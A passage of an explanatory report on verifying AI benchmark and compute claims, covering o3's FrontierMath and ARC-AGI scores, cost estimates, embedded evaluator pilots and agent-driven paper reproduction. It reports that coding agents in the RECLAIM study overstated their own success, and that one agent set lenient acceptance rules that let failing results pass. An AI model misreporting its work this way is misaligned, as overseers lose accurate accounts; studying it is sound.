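Service failures can also distort a score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests AI models, ran xAI's Grok 4 on 48 very hard mathematics problems in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, eight requests failed, and such failures generally counted as wrong answers. Grok 4 got one problem right, or 2%. If those eight requests had gone through, the score could have been as high as 19%.

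### How much the token count varies

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, reports tests of nine models, seven of them closed. Five were reasoning models. The tests covered AIME, GPQA Diamond, a large set of olympiad problems, calendar planning, mazes, spatial relations, and two new sets of problems that are hard even for ordinary computer programs. The researchers asked each question five times, usually at a temperature of 1.0, and counted both reasoning and answer tokens.

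Models with similar scores sometimes used very different numbers of tokens. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. A model's token use also varied between runs on the same question, even when it answered correctly all five times, and it varied more for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Balachandran and colleagues call this variation cost nondeterminism.

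An estimate of token use from one run is therefore only a sample. If a model uses 10,000 tokens per question on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000, one question could easily use 50% more or fewer tokens than the average. Over a 30-question exam some of the variation cancels out, and the total has a standard deviation of about 27,000 tokens on an average of 300,000, or 9%. Two runs of the same system would typically differ by more than that, so checking a claim that a new method uses 10% fewer tokens takes repeated runs, just as checking a small gain in accuracy does.

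The study also measured GPT-4o's pass@k (called best-of-n in the paper) with up to 256 attempts per problem. On 100 easier problems about finding the shortest route through a set of points, the score rose from 42% to 95%, close to o1's. On AIME 2025, it rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, much like the brute-force curves that Forethought compared with OpenAI's o1 chart. On 100 harder route problems, the extra attempts hardly helped.

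Paid access also limited the study. Anthropic allowed only two or three calls a minute to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that rate, asking all 4,428 olympiad questions five times would have taken five to eight days, and the researchers completed three rounds. Google began withdrawing Gemini 2.0 Pro during the study, which ended two of that model's tests after four rounds.

### The o3 score on FrontierMath

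FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved 25.2% of them, compared with 2.0% for earlier models (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). After OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model and measured about 10% (Gülen, 2025).

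Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems, so a third group couldn't repeat either measurement.

Compute is the first of three explanations people offered for the gap. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the score of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, according to Gülen. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI wrote that the institute didn't know what the higher score meant, and suggested extreme compute, tools, additional software or a majority vote as possibilities. He was fairly sure that no customer could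 get that level of performance. A similar gap appeared with the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer also said that OpenAI's results relied on much longer reasoning than users could get.

The second is that the model had changed. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had tuned the released o3 for everyday use and speed. OpenAI also confirmed to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a different benchmark, that the released o3 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December.

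The third is the question set. OpenAI may have used an earlier version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, likewise reported that both the model and the questions had changed. But the questions probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 right answers. If the larger set included all 180, those 45 answers would give o3 a score of at least 15.5%.

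OpenAI's own statements support the first two explanations, but outsiders can't work out how much each contributed. No one has reproduced the 25% score, and customers can't test it because they can't use the December model or its compute setting. The benchmark has also changed. Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025. In June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. Scores from the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

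Epoch AI's held-out problems do let it check whether OpenAI's models benefit from the company's access to solutions. OpenAI could see the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in an earlier version of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section. GPT-5 Pro took this test twice and solved six problems each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved eight different problems over the two runs, including five of the 20 held-out problems and three of the other 28. These results show no sign of an advantage, though the numbers are small.

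### What o3 cost per task

ARC Prize's benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that are easy for people and were hard for earlier AI models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) is more useful to an outsider than the FrontierMath announcement because it reports the compute alongside the score. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran the December version of o3 with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024. On 100 puzzles kept out of public view, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples, using 33.5 million tokens. With 1,024 samples it scored 87.5% and used 5.7 billion tokens, about 170 times as many.

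Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run probably repeated the same process more times. It took 13.8 minutes per task instead of 1.3, about 11 times as long. An outsider who judged by the delay would have badly underestimated the compute. ARC Prize doesn't say how o3 chose its answer from the samples, but speculates that it searched possible lines of reasoning, guided by another model.

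OpenAI had not set a price for o3 at the time, so ARC Prize estimated the cost and later revised its estimate twice. In December 2024, according to Simon Willison, ARC Prize estimated that the 6-sample run on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677. That run used 111 million tokens, which implies a price of about $60 per million. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, which is about ten times as high, and in December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million. The table applies each price to the same token counts.

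| Price used | Price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2024 | About $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro price, March 2025 | About $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro price, December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* describes a revision of the estimated cost per task from around $3,000 to around $30,000. The estimate rose because the assumed price changed, while the system stayed the same.

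Publishing token counts also lets outsiders find mistakes. ARC Prize's current table gives $66,772 for the 6-sample run on the public puzzles, but 111 million tokens at $80 per million cost $8,880. That row apparently still uses the o1-pro price. A discrepancy in the 1,024-sample run on the same puzzles is harder to explain. ARC Prize describes that setting as 172 times the compute, but the run used only 86 times as many tokens as the 6-sample run. Willison multiplied $6,677 by 172 and got $1.15 million for the larger run, but its 9.5 billion tokens would have cost $570,000 at the price then in effect.

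ARC Prize now requires a measure of efficiency, such as cost, with every reported score. The 87.5% result exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 cost limit and didn't qualify for the public leaderboard. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and marks some costs as provisional.

The December scores came from a model that customers can't use. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI said that the December model had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training set and had used more test-time compute than the released model offers. Every score in OpenAI's release announcement came from high effort, but in ARC Prize's test at that setting, o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Its score on all 100 could therefore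 be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. ARC Prize declined to rank the result, partly because earlier answers were more accurate than later ones.

### Changing scores in September 2026

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) went from 4.2% to 2% and back. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the score of Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The current Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so these scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers.

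OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, surrounding software and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. OpenAI also noted in its announcement that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". A maximum may be partly luck, and it can come from a setting that customers can't buy. One change doubled an older model's cybersecurity score to 11.5%, but OpenAI considered reversing it because the higher score came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell.

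Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, show how much a result can depend on the test setup. ARC Prize measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of supporting tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard set. Both scores are valid, and outsiders know that the tools produced the difference. They didn't have this kind of information about the setup behind OpenAI's 2024 FrontierMath claim.

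### A checked proof and an unchecked account of compute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time from a smooth start and under a smooth outside force. The proof resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Outsiders can check it without access to the system that produced it, because OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A program confirms that each step follows from the ones before, so mathematicians only need to check that the theorem in the Lean file matches the official problem. Scientific American wrote that such a check all but guarantees correctness.

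Checking the proof can't confirm how OpenAI found it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that can use tools and exchange messages) found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

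| Claim | What would check it | Can an outsider do so? |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem is true | The Lean file and a reading of its statement | Yes |
| The agents used about 130 billion output tokens | OpenAI's usage records | No |
| The system found the method independently | The prompts, the agents' messages and the training data | No |
| This amount of compute is enough to find such a proof | Several runs of the same system, and runs with less compute | No, since the model is internal |

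The figures are consistent with one another, though they could still be wrong. If 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, each averaged 41 tokens a second, which is plausible for a model that writes almost continuously. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. These estimates leave out the tokens that agents read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

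"About 10,000 agents in 88 hours" also doesn't describe a procedure someone could repeat. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They used the coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on, and they switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The published account describes one successful run, so readers can't tell from it how often the same effort would succeed or whether a tenth of the compute would have been enough.

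People also dispute where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning of Buckmaster's work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on a related one. OpenAI says rumours prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The Lean check can't settle this, because it would give the same result wherever the method came from.

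### What inside evaluators can check and publish

The companies hold some of the missing evidence, and in 2026 they began to show more of it to selected outsiders. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

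In September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. That November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilots as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of evaluators.

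Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one internal model. They can read raw reasoning traces, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and some of OpenAI's private tests of whether its models deceive people or cheat. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

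Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. It therefore couldn't publish a finding about the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof while that model remained internal. An OpenAI oversight committee will receive the full version. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so readers will be able to see some of the gaps.

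Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has a longer pilot. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages such behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

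Neither pilot's published scope covers benchmark scores or compute budgets. People who can read raw traces and transcripts could probably see how many attempts a system makes and how it picks one, but they would need permission to study that question and publish the answer. An earlier proposal in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would fit claims about scores and compute better. Under it, inside evaluators would try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. The same approach could test a claim that a model reached a given score with a given number of tokens.

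Even claims within an agreed scope may be hard to settle. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed an AI safety pilot. That could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

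## Costs, licences and incentives that limit reproduction

Evaluators inside OpenAI work under contracts that limit what they can publish. The largest providers' terms also forbid ordinary customers from fine-tuning a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, a common way of rebuilding a reasoning model.

### Terms of service and copyright

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers own the text that Claude writes for them, but they may not use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "Using Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit using it "to develop any artificial intelligence models that compete with our products and services". OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has almost the same restriction, but allows a "Permitted Exception".

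If a university group buys 10,000 solutions from Claude to publish as a training set, it owns the text. But it is unclear what Anthropic's clause counts as competing and whom the clause binds. A free model with 7 billion parameters is hardly a rival to Claude, but the clause has no exemption for research. Someone who only downloads the dataset may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms. The group that published it did agree, and those terms also forbid helping a third party do what the clause restricts.

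Researchers have used closed models as teachers anyway. The second report of the O1 Replication Journey described training on text generated by o1, and one version of s1K pairs its questions with traces from Claude 3.7. Anyone who builds on such data has to judge whether the provider would treat the resulting model as a competitor.

Open-weight teachers avoid the problem. DeepSeek explicitly allows others to train models on R1's output, and most of the large public trace sets come from R1 or Alibaba's QwQ. Licences are probably only part of the reason these two models are used so often. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning, so others cannot copy full traces, and OpenThoughts chose QwQ because its traces produced better student models.

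The clauses on competing models don't stop a group from publishing a closed model's answers for others to regrade. However, OpenAI's European terms prohibit collecting output by automated means, which would rule out gathering thousands of answers by script.

Contest questions raise a separate copyright issue because their authors or publishers usually own them. In January 2025, Hugging Face disabled a widely used copy of the MATH test after a takedown notice from Art of Problem Solving, a company that publishes contest mathematics. Other copies stayed online, so researchers could still run the test. But a training set that mixes problems from many contests could lose some of them the same way, and then nobody could retrain on exactly the same data.

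### Why companies withhold, and the replies

Anthropic gives its reasons in *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* It argues that a model trained on Claude's output won't have Claude's safety measures, and that Anthropic can't monitor how people use that model. It also objects to customers using Anthropic's investment to build direct competitors. OpenAI named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding o1's raw traces.

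Some evidence supports the safety argument. OpenThinker3-7B gave harmful answers far more often after training on reasoning traces. But those traces came from QwQ, an open-weight model, so a ban on training with closed models' output would not have prevented this. The argument also doesn't apply to other things a company could release, such as the answers behind a benchmark score.

In *Position*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) reply to the argument about competitors. They write that if a paper contains enough detail for others to rebuild the method, the company gains only a little time by withholding the code. They add that without this detail, the paper has little scientific value because nobody can reproduce it.

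DeepSeek's R1 paper left out enough detail that the DAPO team's first attempt to reproduce its results fell far short of DeepSeek's score. Researchers still learned from it that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards works, and several groups confirmed this with their own code. An incomplete paper can therefore be useful, but outsiders can't check its exact numbers.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also reject two excuses that are common outside companies. The first is that nobody had time to tidy the code, but they argue that untidy code also makes the results less reliable. The second is that the developer has left, but they think preparing the code should have been part of that person's job.

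As a compromise for companies, they mention releasing the trained model and the code for running it, possibly under a restrictive licence. That would be enough to re-run the experiments behind most claims about inference-time compute. Where even this is impossible, they want reviewers to see the experiment logs, which record how the scores developed during training and testing, and the model's raw results with the scoring program, so that a reviewer can recompute the published number.

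The second check amounts to re-scoring, which takes little time. When five experienced reviewers tried it, a short scoring script took about 5 minutes and a longer one 45 minutes to an hour. But authors could forge the results files, and reviewers can't rule out from the logs that a model trained on the test questions.

### What disclosure laws require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the training data, using the European Commission's template. The deadline for older models is August 2027. The template asks for the main public datasets, the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, and whether the company trained on its users' data or on text from other AI models. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a similar high-level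 summary that covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted material, and roughly how many data points they contain.

These summaries can help with contamination. If a developer names a public dataset, outsiders can search it for test questions.

The summaries these two laws require can't support a re-run, because retraining needs the data themselves. DeepSeek's R1 paper gives more detail than a summary would, including the number of examples in each training set, but outsiders still can't rebuild those sets from the counts. Neither law requires companies to release an exact data mix like the one released with Olmo 3, and under the AI Act companies are to take trade secrets into account when writing their summaries.

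### Cost and decay

A re-run can be legal but too expensive. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce papers, prices an H100, a high-end GPU, at $2 an hour. At that price, the 4,800 GPU-hours of NVIDIA's olympiad run would cost about $9,600. Repeating the run ten times to see how often the system earns a gold medal would cost about $96,000.

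The group at the University of Illinois had access to a national supercomputer, but still had to limit costs. It accepted only results it expected to be able to reproduce in at most 96 H100-hours, or $192. Fine-tuning s1 would fit under that limit, while training DeepScaleR or OpenThinker3-7B would not. It also excluded papers that depend on paid access to a closed model, and left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of the agents it tested because of their cost. Its findings therefore don't cover the most expensive claims about inference-time compute, or those about closed models.

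An outsider often can't tell in advance what a re-run will cost. Salunkhe and colleagues could take a cost estimate directly from only 20 of their 100 papers, and had to work out estimates for the other 80 themselves.

On 15 July 2026, Hugging Face opened a public challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, with the help of AI agents. All 750 places with free GPU credit were taken by 17 July, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026).

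Reproduction gets harder over time because software goes out of date. Pape and colleagues found that 44 of 200 inference engines had gone six months without a change to their main code. All but one were programs that researchers run on their own machines. An engine that is no longer updated may still work on the original hardware but fail on newer GPUs or with newer libraries.

Hardware can make even recent papers hard to reproduce. The Illinois supercomputer uses a different type of processor from most servers, and some packages have no ready-made version for it. This accounted for five of the eight runs in which one agent, MiniMax-M2.7, failed to install the software for a paper whose authors had released everything. Another agent solved one such problem by building the missing package from its source code.

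Companies can withdraw closed models entirely, as Google began to do with Gemini 2.0 Pro while Balachandran and colleagues were testing it. Researchers can repeat a test years later if they keep a copy of an open-weight model and its software, but they can't keep a copy of a model that runs only on a company's servers.

### What conferences ask for and what they check

Conferences could require authors to release more, since researchers need to publish there. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, requires every submission to include a checklist that covers reproducibility and other topics. *FormCoach* (2025), an unrelated paper, reprints the instructions. The organisers reject papers without the checklist before review, but they generally don't reject a paper because its authors answered "No" to a question. Authors can therefore admit that they haven't released their code and still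 have the paper accepted.

According to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), ECCV, like NeurIPS, has reviewers look at a checklist but doesn't make public code mandatory. IJCAI doesn't require code if reviewers are satisfied with the description in the paper. ICLR encourages a reproducibility statement but requires neither the statement nor the code.

Reviewers rarely test the answers that authors give on the NeurIPS checklist. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who made up the results could fill it in just as easily. An automated assistant that compares the answers with the paper's text has the same weakness. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng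 (2026) describe a test in which rewording the authors' explanations improved the assistant's ratings although the papers hadn't changed.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent compare 100 randomly chosen empirical papers accepted at the conference with their code. They found code for 87 of the papers, but the agent could find the code behind every result it traced in only 8. Salunkhe and colleagues found that about 86% of the NeurIPS 2025 papers in their sample came with code, counting only those that reported experiments and had no blocked materials.

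Iversen and colleagues' agent also reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code, mostly missing pieces or differences between a paper's description and its code. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. The agent read the code and ran some checks but didn't repeat whole experiments, so the audit can't show how many published scores were wrong.

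Code release may be declining. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, and had been falling since 2023 at two of them. Papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. This could encourage researchers to share code, but the code may not cause the difference, since groups with stronger papers or better funding may be more likely to release it.

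Researchers have less to gain from checking other people's work. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), which has run since 2018, became an official NeurIPS track this year and accepted 16 papers. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 3,400 papers that were also available as preprints. Even in this track, sharing code is "strongly recommended" but not required, according to NeurIPS.

Before publishing its proceedings, the STAI-X 2026 conference ran an AI agent on the code of all 36 accepted papers and excluded those with unresolved problems. Authors first filled in a form for each table or figure, giving the command that reproduces it, the expected result and anything that outsiders can't run. Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with a made-up paper that reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, while its code produces 0.64 and 0.36. The code's results are the squares of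 the reported ones because it leaves out a square root. The author corrects the code, and the agent runs it again.

The agent checked 133 tables and figures and failed to reproduce 85. In 68 of those cases it requested nothing from the authors, either because they had already declared the reason, such as private data or a very long run, or because the failure didn't call for a correction. The human reviewers approved 20 requests for changes or explanations, three of them for results that had run successfully. The authors resolved all 20 to the reviewers' satisfaction, although some results remained unreproduced.

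This worked for 36 papers, but a conference with thousands would need far more computing and many more reviewers. The MLSys 2026 conference used a similar process, but for some papers its agent read the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training.

For comparison, many economics journals publish an article's data and code. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on 4,452 of these data and code packages and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be anything from a rounding difference to a serious error, so most of the articles aren't necessarily wrong. But the result suggests that releasing data and code isn't enough unless someone also runs the code before publication.

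### Handing the work to AI agents

Much of the labour in a reproduction is installing software, fixing errors and waiting for experiments, and AI agents can now do this work. For RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues selected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and chose one result from each to reproduce, with a set tolerance and GPU budget. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agent received the paper and whatever its authors had released, and had to obtain the target result by running an experiment itself.

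Four agents each tried every paper once. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, then graded each attempt by tracing the reported number back to the run that produced it. An agent that copied the number from the paper scored zero.

| What the authors released | Share of 687 NeurIPS papers | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best of the four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 14 of 34 | 41% |
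| Code and data, but no trained model | 44% | 9 of 33 | 27% |
| No code, but public data | 13% | 4 of 33 | 15% |

The remaining 10% of the 687 papers had blocked materials or no experiments. Chance could easily produce the difference between the first two rows, but not the difference between the first and last.

For the papers in the first row, the authors had released everything the agent needed, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash still failed on 20 of 34. Lack of computing power wasn't the main reason, as the agents used less than a fifth of the GPU time they had, and failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write new code for the method and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 38, the agent measured the wrong released model or file. Most of the successful runs started from the authors' script.

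The agents' reports of their own success were also unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, while the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had only 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27. The grader makes mistakes too. Human graders scored the same attempts without seeing its scores, and its agreement with them on which papers the agents had reproduced was 0.82 in F1, where 1 is perfect agreement.

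A failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues didn't have people repeat these experiments, so they can't tell whether the agent, random variation or the paper was responsible.

The four agents' attempts cost an average of $12.21 each, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. That is cheap enough to run an agent several times on one paper, and stronger agents would probably do better. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter agent, trained specifically to replicate papers, that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it hadn't trained on.

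People can do much better without the authors' code, at least when they have enough time. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a project in which Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers. He succeeded with 63.5%, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims, so his rates aren't directly comparable with RECLAIM's.

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) report much higher success. They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, four papers on using machine learning to solve or discover equations in science, and ran it three times on each without access to the authors' code. The agent listed the claims to reproduce and set a rule for accepting each one. An external program then checked that every accepted result came from a recorded run and wasn't a copy of the paper's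 figure. The runs took between 1.2 and 13 hours, and all 158 claims on the agent's lists passed.

Hans and Bilionis then compared 39 of the numerical results with fixed thresholds drawn mostly from the accuracy reported in the original papers. Two results missed their thresholds. One solution of the Schrödinger equation had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%, and one coefficient in a fluid-flow problem was off by 16.4% against a threshold of 10%. Both had passed because they met the agent's own rules.

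Those rules also varied between runs. For one paper, the three runs used the same kind of rule for only 5 of 11 claims, sometimes treating a claim as a number to match and sometimes as a general pattern. For another paper, the number of claims listed ranged from 8 to 25. A result of "all claims matched" therefore depends on which claims the agent listed and how strictly it judged them.

The gap between this study and RECLAIM has several possible causes. GPT-5.4 is probably a stronger agent than the four in RECLAIM. Two of this study's four papers needed only a laptop, and three date from 2016 and 2017, so GPT-5.4 may have seen public code for their methods during training.

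The ICML challenge tried the same approach on a much larger scale. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers). For 23% of the papers, someone contradicted or disputed at least one claim. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

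Some of the disputes led to corrections, including one to an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes inputs equal in length. Others arose from the checkers' own mistakes. Dong and colleagues describe a case where the organisers withdrew a charge against a paper after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Agents made the attempts cheap, but the organisers re-checked every claim that a result was false, so deciding which failures were real still took people's time.
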